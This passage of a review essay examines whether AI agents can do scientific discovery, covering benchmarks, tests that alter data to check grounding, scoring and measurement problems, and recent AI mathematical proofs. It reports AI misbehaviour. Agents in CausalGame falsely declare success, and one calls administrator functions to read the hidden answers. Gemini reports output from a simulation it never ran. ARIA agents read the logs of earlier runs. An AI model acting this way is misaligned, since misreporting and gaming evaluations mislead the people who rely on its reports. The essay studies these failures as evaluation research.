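P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then predicted success on the laboratory tasks from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

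Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. But these shares depend on how much each factor varied in the experiment. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Sonnet 4.5. The two scaffolds, which the researchers acknowledge were minimal, differed mainly in whether the model had to write out its thoughts before each action. Scaffolds this similar would seem to make little difference even if better ones could help. ARIA found that in invented worlds, general-purpose tools helped very little, but Schema, a more specialised scaffold, made a clear difference.

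Another of their experiments started an agent partway through an earlier run by replaying the previous agent's actions and results. In procedural domains, replaying one or two steps of a successful run was enough to improve the success rate. In ion identification, molecular structure and chemical synthesis planning, agents improved only when they took over with one or two steps left.

Ríos-García and colleagues see this as further evidence that the weakness lies in the model and that more context can't fix it. But a successful chemical analysis may well begin with ordinary measurements that any agent would make, so being given them would save little work. Near the end, the record practically contains the answer. A more informative version of the test would give the model all the evidence and none of the reasoning, as GX-Chen and colleagues did in their game about which objects switch on a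 machine.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) change the data and check whether a model's answer changes with it, rather than relying on what the model writes about its reasoning. Most of their results come from 18 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. Agents answer each question by analysing the study's data.

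One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data:

- **Harmless change:** they shuffle the order of the cells and genes, which shouldn't affect the answer.
- **Withdrawal:** they delete PECAM1 from the data.
- **Reversal:** they swap the values of PECAM1 with those of another option, PAX7, so that the data now point to PAX7.

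A correct answer to the original question counts as grounded in evidence only if the same agent also passes two tests. After the withdrawal, it must change its answer or say that the data aren't enough to answer the question, and after the reversal, it must switch to the newly supported option.

All 16 runs on the tendon question gave the right answer with the original data. After the deletion, all 16 still chose PECAM1, and only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 said the data couldn't settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it as "the only option left". After the swap, five runs switched to PAX7. Only Haiku's three runs passed both tests.

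The table gives the results for all 18 questions.

| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Right and grounded in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, and 41% of their answers were both right and grounded. Haiku, the weakest model, responded most to the evidence, though when evidence was withdrawn it sometimes changed its answer without mentioning that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit statement, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

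Some of this behaviour is defensible, because the agents had to choose an option and ruling out the others is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the share of credit that agents earned by keeping their original answer after a withdrawal fell by more than half.

Keeping an answer that the data contradict can also be rational. Suppose a biologist thinks the odds are 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1 rather than PAX7 marks these cells, and that one file in 1,000 has the two labels swapped. Data pointing to PAX7 would lower those odds only to about 10 to 1, so the biologist should still answer PECAM1 and report a probable labelling error. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. When the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only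 67% of the time.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, both in the data and in the questions.

| Claude models on the ten tasks | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Right without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Right and grounded in evidence | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. Most likely, their knowledge of the genes had often overridden the analysis. This experiment is close to the one missing from the tests of altered physical laws, because it removes the familiar names but keeps the data and the analysis the same. However, there were only ten tasks, and the names may also have influenced the agents in other ways.

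Answers from memory score well here because the questions come from published conclusions. New data are most valuable when the published conclusion is wrong or doesn't exist, and in those cases an agent that answers from memory will miss the discovery.

However, an agent can still analyze data poorly when it has no answer to remember. On four genetics problems with synthetic data, the Claude models' answers changed with the data about as consistently as they agreed between repeated runs, but Opus 5.5 solved 42% of the original problems, Sonnet 5 solved 17%, and Haiku solved none.

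### Whether a scaffold can supply the discipline

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes a scaffold that makes an agent keep track of its beliefs. Under its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. The software lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. Nobody can delete an entry, so a reader can follow each hypothesis from proposal to verdict.

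The questions were about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 proposed a plausible textbook explanation, gave it a probability of 0.50, and lowered that to 0.14 after testing. It then refined the explanation and gave the new version a probability of 0.58, which it later lowered to 0.18. These failures led it to an exception that became part of its final theory.

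Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, with three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update directly followed new evidence 78% of the time. Much of that difference arises because the protocol prompts the agent for a probability whenever it attaches evidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

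The agent also sets its own probabilities and certifies its own computations as trustworthy. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Perhaps the agent was confident only in good ideas, or perhaps it didn't test its favoured ideas hard enough, as happens with models that show confirmation bias in rule-finding games. A register can't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't ensure that a weak model will use it well. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any of the results.

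*Model Discovery Agent* describes a system that takes these judgments away from the LLM. The LLM's only job is to propose candidate models of the system under study, and ordinary code does the rest:

1. It fits each candidate to the data.
2. It weights each one in proportion to e^(−BIC/2), where BIC is a score that is lower for models that fit well with few adjustable numbers. A model whose score is 6 points lower than a rival's gets about 20 times the weight.
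3. It runs the experiment on which the weighted candidates disagree most.
4. If even the best candidate predicts poorly, it asks the LLM for new ones.

The system generally needed fewer experiments than the alternatives to predict simulated chemical reactions well when GPT-5.6 Luna proposed the candidate laws. It still failed on some reactions. In one, the rate was proportional to a power of a concentration, but after 15 experiments the system favoured a law in which the rate levels off. Its error was 0.115, more than twice the limit for a pass. The system can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong law if the right one isn't among the candidates, or if the experiments so far don't separate it from a rival.

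In tests on simulated neurons, the same LLM, given the system's experimental data and asked to predict new results directly, was less accurate than the system, so the system's advantage didn't come only from choosing good experiments. But the LLM had no tools for analysing the data, which may have mattered a lot.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that reasoning at length can make a large difference. In their main test, an agent runs experiments to identify one of eight invented proteins. The agent is told how likely each result is for each protein, so it can calculate the correct probability of each protein after every experiment. Models that didn't reason at length ended up assigning the right protein a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal investigator would. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal investigator when it reasoned at length.

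In a harder version, the calculation requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, unable to run code, reported output from a simulation it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote and ran the simulation and matched the ideal investigator. Filbry and colleagues suggest that modern models may no longer need strict scaffolds for updating beliefs.

That conclusion holds best when someone has already stated the hypotheses and the probability of each result. An agent in a chemistry task must first notice that a result bears on its hypothesis, and many agents in the trace study seem to have failed at this step. Keeping a written record may also still help. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, models often gave contradictory probabilities, such as 60% and 50% for two outcomes that can't both happen. The better models rarely did this within a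 single chat. The researchers therefore recommend looser scaffolds that still store the agent's beliefs between conversations.

### Whether the process matters if the answer is right

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that if an agent reaches the right answer while ignoring evidence against it, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem. One of them, Kevin Jablonka, told Science News that you typically can't trust a scientific result without trusting the process behind it. Similarly, most philosophers would say that you don't know the time if you read it off a stopped clock that happens to be right, because the clock would have given the same answer an hour later.

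The opposing view is that where an idea came from doesn't matter as long as someone can check it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and nobody rejects the structure for that reason. When Lean accepts a proof by Claude, the theorem is true however Claude found it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the external check is itself a sound process. In practice, this depends on having a good check available. Mathematics has one, which is why Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trace study, exempt that field from their case against autonomy. In materials science, they point out, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.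 Such checks require the same careful handling of evidence that the agents often lacked.

A common reply is that human scientists don't reason tidily either. Most students in Wason's experiment tested their guesses badly, and crystallographers resisted Shechtman's diffraction pattern for years. Ríos-García and colleagues didn't label any records of human chemists at work, so nobody knows how often a chemist would "ignore evidence" by their definition. On this view, science is reliable because rival scientists repeat each other's experiments and look for mistakes, and they can check an agent's results the same way.

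Ríos-García and colleagues accept that peer review, replication and reputational risk hold human scientists accountable, but point out that agents face none of these pressures. People could review and replicate agents' work, but agents may produce results much faster than people can repeat the experiments.

LLM reviewers would help only if they checked whether a run followed the evidence. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original answer and had it grade runs, without telling it that the data might have been altered. When they had reversed the data, it nearly always scored runs that kept the original answer above those that followed the evidence. After they told it that matching the original answer was not enough, it usually preferred the runs that followed the evidence.

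How an agent reached its answer matters most when checking the answer independently is slow or expensive. A record of the agent's hypotheses and tests can help people decide which results are worth months of laboratory work, but only if it reflects what led to the answer. When the evidence is a data file, people can test this by altering the file and running the agent again to see whether the answer changes.

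## Problems in measuring the ability

Many scores in these studies depend on choices that have little to do with the models, such as how many rules a test contains or which of several runs its designers publish, and some of these choices can double a score.

### Too few rules

Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the ten rules in *Numberwang*. If it could find only 12% of such rules, it would get four or more out of ten about once in 40 tries, and if it could find 74%, it would get four or fewer about as often. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the model can find few such rules or most of them.

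Testing the model on more rules would narrow the interval. If Sonnet had found 24 of the 60 rules that eggsyntax and Case wrote, the interval would have been about 28% to 53%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would have required roughly 370 rules. Repeating the same ten rules helps much less, because it measures how consistent the model is on those ten and gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

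Counting the rules an agent must discover can also make a test look larger than it is. ARIA has about 25 rules across only five invented worlds, and an agent that misunderstands one instrument may miss several rules in the same world.

### Publishing the best run

ARIA counted only the best of each model's three runs in each world. On a pass-or-fail task, this amounts to reporting pass@3. A model that succeeds half the time would score 87.5%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 99.9%. Counting only the best run overstates how often both models succeed and shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about 12.

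The effect is smaller when the score is a count. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of finding each of a world's five rules. On average, a single run finds 2.5 rules and the best of three finds about 3.4. Publishing the average next to the best would require no extra runs. ARIA showed the results of all 50 runs in its alloy task.

### Ignoring false claims

Because ARIA doesn't penalise false rules, a theory with three true rules gets the same score as one that adds two made-up ones. Both find 60% of a world's five rules, but only 60% of the claims in the second theory are true. A standard way to combine the two figures is

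F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's claims that are true and R is the share of the true rules that it found. The careful theory scores 0.75 and the other one 0.60. A score like this also removes the incentive to submit every rule the model can think of.

Agents do make false claims of success. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models by having each agent design a military drone, choosing how much armour to put on seven components. The agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees only the ones that come back. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining why the design works, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

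MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) explains one of the game's traps. A working antenna gives off a signal that attracts the enemy, so the best design leaves the antenna so weak that a storm soon breaks it. The surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas, which makes protecting the antenna seem sensible.

In 39 sessions, the agent declared success although its design's measured survival rate was well below the rate needed to win. Chen and colleagues measured survival themselves, so these claims didn't affect the scores, but someone who had only the agent's report would have believed them.

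### Models as judges

A program can't easily grade an explanation in ordinary language the way it can check a prediction, so many researchers use an LLM judge. Sometimes the judge is also one of the models being tested. Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged *Numberwang* and ranked first in it, and GPT-6 Astra graded explanations in SciGame, including its own. In ARIA, GPT and Gemini models vote on theories that GPT and Gemini models submitted.

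A judge may prefer answers phrased the way it would phrase them, or share the misconception that misled the contestant. ARIA reports that its judges have always agreed on the score so far, and that people have checked many of the results. If each judge favoured its own model family, the two would disagree, so their agreement is good evidence against that bias, but weaker evidence against mistakes that both would make.

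Chen and colleagues used three judges from different developers, including a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, which also played. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the differences in scores come from the sessions and close to 0 when they come from the judges. The correlation was 0.89 for whether a report cited concrete experimental results but only 0.61 to 0.64 for whether it identified the hidden mechanism.

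The researchers say the figures are lower because 87% to 92% of sessions got zero for the mechanism, so a few disagreements have a large effect. That is reasonable, but the sessions the judges disagree about determine how often agents are found to have understood the game. The finding that only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning is therefore less certain than it looks. The score also covers only what the agent wrote down.

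They therefore checked the designs the agents tried, which requires no judge. In 9.7% of 504 sessions with the antenna trap, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one. In one of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 tested an antenna armour value of 5, saw 70% of its drones survive, and submitted a design with a value of 10.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the work of choosing prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. Too little of this work will make a model look weaker on a test than it is. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions.

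| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used the standard scaffold at medium effort would have reported less than half of what the model could do. The run that scored 99.9% took fewer actions, so it cost about $19,000, compared with $48,000 for the run that scored 38.6%.

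The same two settings, which preserve the model's reasoning and condense older material, had already helped GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game with the settings on, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

It is not obvious which score to compare. In his response to OpenAI's results, which The Decoder reported, Chollet said that letting each developer use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The latest results show why readers need that information. The figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those for the standard scaffold come from Faisal.

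| Model | Standard scaffold | Score on ARC Prize's results page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 2.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one column and loses by two in the other.

More reasoning doesn't always improve results. In *CausalGame*, GPT-5.5's drones survived 66.8% of the time at default reasoning effort, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest. The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. MBZUAI reports that five models averaged 60.5% with the basic scaffold and 67.4% with one built for programming.

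Some safety researchers limit elicitation on purpose. When a reader of *Numberwang* suggested a scaffold that would respond to each of the model's answers, for example by telling it to brainstorm again once it had refuted all its hypotheses, eggsyntax was reluctant. He wanted to measure how well models do science, and he felt that many rounds of improving the scaffold would start to make them better at it. The pilot's scores are therefore probably too low.

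### The objection that testing speeds up AI

Another reader objected to running such experiments at all. The reader argued that a benchmark gives developers something to boast about, which helps them raise money and so speeds up AI, even if the benchmark's designers only want to understand AI. The reader's example was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that became a standard benchmark for image recognition. The reader acknowledged that a benchmark might also make people more worried about AI, and wondered what kind of test would be useless for boasting.

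Eggsyntax replied that this is an argument against measuring anything. He argued that without knowing what models can do, nobody can tell what safety measures they need or whether those measures are working. He agreed that measuring an ability can motivate people to improve it, but he thought not knowing about the ability was worse. He also had no particular plans to publish an official benchmark. A third reader was unsure whether hard benchmarks do more harm than good, and thought the answer depended largely on whether the big AI companies already have equally good tests of their own.

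ARC-AGI-3 provides some support for the objection. It has a public leaderboard and large prizes, and OpenAI published its article on raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score only five days after Claude Opus 5's result appeared there. But the article was about existing settings, so it improved the measurement more than the model. A private test like ARIA's seems a reasonable compromise because it informs the public without giving developers anything to train on, but outsiders can't check whether the test is any good.

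### When the answer leaks

In ARIA's early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. The researchers don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and nothing had stopped the agents from reading them. But reading the logs meant the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers now isolate each run.

In *CausalGame*, the software that ran the game leaked information that agents were supposed to learn from data. Some of its replies included the scenario's internal name. From the words "trap" and "env_shift" in one such name, an agent worked out that conditions would change between its experiments and the final test. DeepSeek V4 Pro also called administrator functions that returned the true configuration.

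The leak affected thirteen models, which repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. Chen and colleagues noticed because some reports were suspiciously well informed. They removed the name and the administrator functions before collecting the results they published. In the trials with a leak, knowing the name raised drone survival by 18.5 points on average. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% with the name and 66% without it. The best possible design should save only 78% to 85% of the drones, so something besides a better design may have contributed to the 94% rate.

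Leaks can also happen before a test begins, when a published task or something like it enters a model's training data. Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it nearly quadrupled the record score on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* contrasts this with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less over Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

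One remedy is to keep most of the test secret. Zeng and colleagues explain that 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are for the prize competition. This keeps the exact games secret, but not their general style. To test a commercial model, the organisers also have to send the games to the developer's servers.

Another remedy is to use questions that are newer than the model. *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning* (Manso, 2026) describes a system that turns recent papers into questions and supplies the minimum background needed to answer them. A judge checks both the answer and the reasoning. The test covered 260 papers in seven fields, all published after GPT-5.5's training data ends. GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the questions in quantum physics and 22% in general relativity. Its overall rate was about five times that of o3, a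 model roughly a year older. These tests stop being new as soon as developers train on the papers, so they need regular rebuilding. They also leave out any paper whose result requires experiments or simulations.

ARIA raises the less obvious worry that worlds written with a model's help may be easier for models to work out. A model asked to invent a strange law of chemistry may well choose the one that a related model would guess first. Designers can avoid this by drawing the laws at random, as Ji and colleagues did, or by having people write them, as in DiG-bench. Designers who do use models could check for the problem by testing each model family on worlds written by another.

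### What people score

Few of these studies gave people the same test as the models. ARC-AGI-3 has by far the largest human comparison. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Each received about $130, plus $5 for every game they won, and had one attempt at each game. Earlier data from online players was unsuitable because some of them might already have played anonymously.

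The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people won each one. In the published data on the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who played the easiest game won it, but only two of 14 won one of the hardest.

This is another case of reporting the best of several attempts. If ten people each have a 42% chance of winning a game, at least two of them will win it about 96% of the time. Similarly, in a study cited by *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, crowd-workers averaged 64% on one set of older ARC puzzles, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

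The human standard used for scoring has also changed. At launch, ARC Prize compared the number of actions a model took on each level with the number the second-best player took. Since April 2026, it has used the median player's number, and a model that takes fewer actions than that can earn up to 115% on a level. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 15 and the model 20, the model's score on that level rises from 25% to 56%. ARC Prize says the changes added only about half a point to overall scores, but models were completing very few levels at the time, so the effect on stronger models could be larger.

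A model can score 100% without matching the median person on every level, because a score of 115% on one level can make up for 85% on another. ARC Prize, however, says a score of 100% means that a model matched or beat the median on every level. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% while using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

On these games, the best models now do much better than the average person, who loses more than half the time. But the scoring counts only moves in the game, so a model can compute for any length of time without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, more than twice what a participant earned for a whole session.

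### Whether a score means anything outside its test

Even if ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test, it may measure the wrong ability. People see its games as coloured pictures, whereas a model may receive each picture as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that a model's score depends mainly on how well it perceives the game rather than how well it plans. If so, some of the low scores from early 2026 reflect poor perception more than poor reasoning.

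ARC Prize's own technical paper takes the opposite view, according to The Decoder. The argument is that Claude Opus 4.6 did almost perfectly on one game once it had a hand-made scaffold, so how it perceived the game can't have been the main obstacle. But a scaffold written by someone who knew the game may have directed the model to particular parts of the grid.

Chen and colleagues compared the ranking of models in *CausalGame* with rankings from other tests. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was below 0.35 for tests of expert knowledge, programming, tool use and reading long documents, and for a ranking based on users' preferences. The highest correlation was 0.48, with a test of what models know and how often they make things up. Rankings from the game's own two versions, one with repeated experiments and one with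 a single answer, had a correlation of 0.65. The researchers conclude that existing tests mostly don't measure the ability to think causally.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0 and 0.63, and a measured 0.65 with one between 0.38 and 0.82. All the models saved between 59% and 68% of their drones, so luck could easily change their order. Such random error lowers the game's correlation with any other measure. If 0.65 is a fair measure of how repeatable the ranking is, even a perfect test of the same ability would have a correlation of only about 0.81 (√0.65) with the game. Correcting for this error raises the 0.35 to 0.43, which is still fairly low.

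Even if the game measures a distinct ability, it might be only skill at this particular drone game. A high correlation between models' scores on the game and on other tests of discovery, such as *NewtonBench* or *DiscoverPhysics*, would be much better evidence of a general ability to do science, but the researchers did not make this comparison.

Another of their experiments shows that the game at least partly measures what it should. When the agents received a balanced sample of drones instead of only the survivors, the survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The best possible rate is around 82%, so misleading data account for roughly half the shortfall, and the rest must have other causes, such as poor searching. Understanding the mechanism also seems to help. Among agents whose experiments had gone well, those that had identified the mechanism did 3 points better in the final test than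 in their experiments. The others did 4.5 points worse, probably because they had mistaken a lucky batch for a good design.

No agent came close to winning reliably, but the newest GPT model in the study was GPT-5.5.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

A score on an artificial game will always leave some doubt about whether a model can make real discoveries. At a summit in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test based on a real discovery. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him suggesting that developers train a system "with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it can, he would call it AGI. He also said at the summit, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), that forming the right questions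 and hypotheses separates great scientists from good ones.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains why general relativity is such a demanding example. Einstein had too little experimental data to find the theory by looking for patterns. He also couldn't have deduced it, because its basic assumptions were themselves the discovery. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks an LLM could plausibly derive the consequences if given those assumptions, but has no way to make the jump to them. He bases his argument on the history of physics, not on an experiment with a model, so a model that passed the test would refute it.

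Success would be very strong evidence, because the theory is true, important and absent from the training data. But 1911 may be a few years too late to test the jump that Zahavy describes. By then Einstein had already published his starting point, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a training set of everything up to 1911 would include it.

Keeping out later knowledge would also be difficult. Scanned books often have the wrong date or a modern introduction, and researchers who train the model to answer questions may unintentionally pass on hints. Even asking it to reconcile gravity with special relativity tells it which problem to work on. If the researchers ran it thousands of times and searched the output for Einstein's equations, they would be using knowledge that no one had in 1911 to pick out the right answer.

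The model's failure to find the theory would show very little. Far less text exists from before 1911 than from today, so the model might fail because it was poorly trained. Almost every physicist of the time also failed to find the theory, and nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence.

Some researchers have started on smaller versions. According to *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026), an item on the Chinese finance site 金融界, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 and tried to get it to rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity. The name suggests an earlier cutoff, which would remove Einstein's head start but leave even less text to learn from. *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*, an article in the German magazine Spektrum, describes a wider effort to test whether models trained only on historical knowledge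 can repeat famous breakthroughs.

A test with several steps would be more informative than a single pass or fail. One reader of *Numberwang* suggested giving a model three of Maxwell's four equations of electromagnetism and the ability to run experiments, to see whether it could find the fourth. Researchers could similarly test a historical model on relativity by giving it all of Einstein's assumptions, then fewer each time, until it could no longer reach the theory.

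## Whether the ability carries over to real research

The designer of an artificial world does part of the scientist's job before the agent starts. In *DiscoverPhysics*, for example, the designers chose what to explain (how particles move) and what to measure (their positions). Experiments were quick and needed few resources. Nobody had to judge whether the law mattered, because the task was to find it.

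Researchers normally have to choose their own questions, devise their own measures, decide which experiments to run, and judge whether the results matter. Suppose you suspect that chatbots become less honest in long conversations. You first have to decide whether the question deserves months of work that could go to another project. No instrument measures honesty, so you have to invent a measure, and a careless one might only detect that long answers contain more mistakes. Each attempted remedy may take days of training on expensive hardware, so you can't try hundreds. If you find that honesty falls slightly after a hundred messages, you still have to judge whether the drop matters.

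AI systems have made their most impressive real discoveries in mathematics, which lacks most of these difficulties. Agents have done much worse at AI research, which has more of them.

### Problems that had defeated people

In November 2026, AI systems settled several famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. One concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers you can calculate from a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have one product for every way of picking an entry from each row without using a column twice. A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion products.

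The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, implies that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI published independent proofs on 23 November, each with a version that Lean can check.

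Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer almost never has an exponential advantage over an ordinary one for yes-or-no questions about random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on its third day and then improved the result twice. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the original conjecture.

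Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis dates from the same month, and TheZvi notes that Google has since produced proofs of its own.

### Whether models only recombine what they have seen

Experts who have studied such proofs often describe them as combinations of known ideas. Four Stanford computer scientists, who had proved a special case of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in August, said the general proof combined known ideas in a completely new and more complicated way (72news.ru, 2026, citing New Scientist).

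A result in statistics drew a similar comment. Researchers who test thousands of hypotheses at once often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among their positive findings. Experts had long assumed that the limit also holds for a common kind of correlated data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that the statistician Edgar Dobriban used the model to construct a counterexample in which the share of false alarms is 10.4%, above the 10% limit. GPT-5.5 had failed after about 20 hours with several agents. Dobriban called the combination of methods unusual but the result "not especially surprising".

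So models may only be recombining known ideas, but that no longer implies a low limit on what they can do. Andris Ambainis had given up hope of solving his own conjecture, although the ideas used in the proof were available to him too. If combining known ideas can answer questions that specialists couldn't, models that only recombine can still produce new knowledge.

Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions, and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. This makes it harder to defend the narrower sceptical claim that models only combine old concepts and never invent new ones. Most human concepts also build on earlier ones, so a sceptic would have to specify in advance what a truly new one would look like.

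In all these cases, though, people had posed the question, and the famous ones had been important for years. A result in particle physics shows how the work can divide. Physicists had long assumed that certain collisions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, could not happen in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) gives this account of how the physicists and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found an exception:

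1. The physicists chose the problem and a special arrangement of the particles in which the assumption fails, building on earlier work by other physicists.
2. They calculated the answer by hand for small numbers of gluons and got extremely long expressions.
3. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, saw a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons.
4. A version of GPT-5.2 with a scaffold derived the same formula separately and proved it after about 12 hours.
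5. The physicists checked the formula against known equations.

The model found something the physicists hadn't, but they had told it where to look. Although the subject is physics, nobody ran an experiment, so the result is more like the proofs than like laboratory work.

According to Anthropic, the same limitation applies to First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed six correct answers, but at least one of its prompts told the model which kind of argument to try. The mathematicians also pointed out that most modern research is about working out what question to ask, which their problems don't test.

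The proofs do not test most of what empirical research involves. An agent proving a theorem does not have to check whether its measurements are faulty or whether it is measuring the right thing. It can also easily make thousands of attempts, because Lean rejects the invalid ones.

### Where discovery has sped up

METR looked for a broader effect in an August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by using public records of discoveries to check whether their pace changed around January 2026. The table gives some of the note's figures.

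| Record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

The acceleration is clearest in security, though some of it may reflect how much money people now spend searching for flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly.

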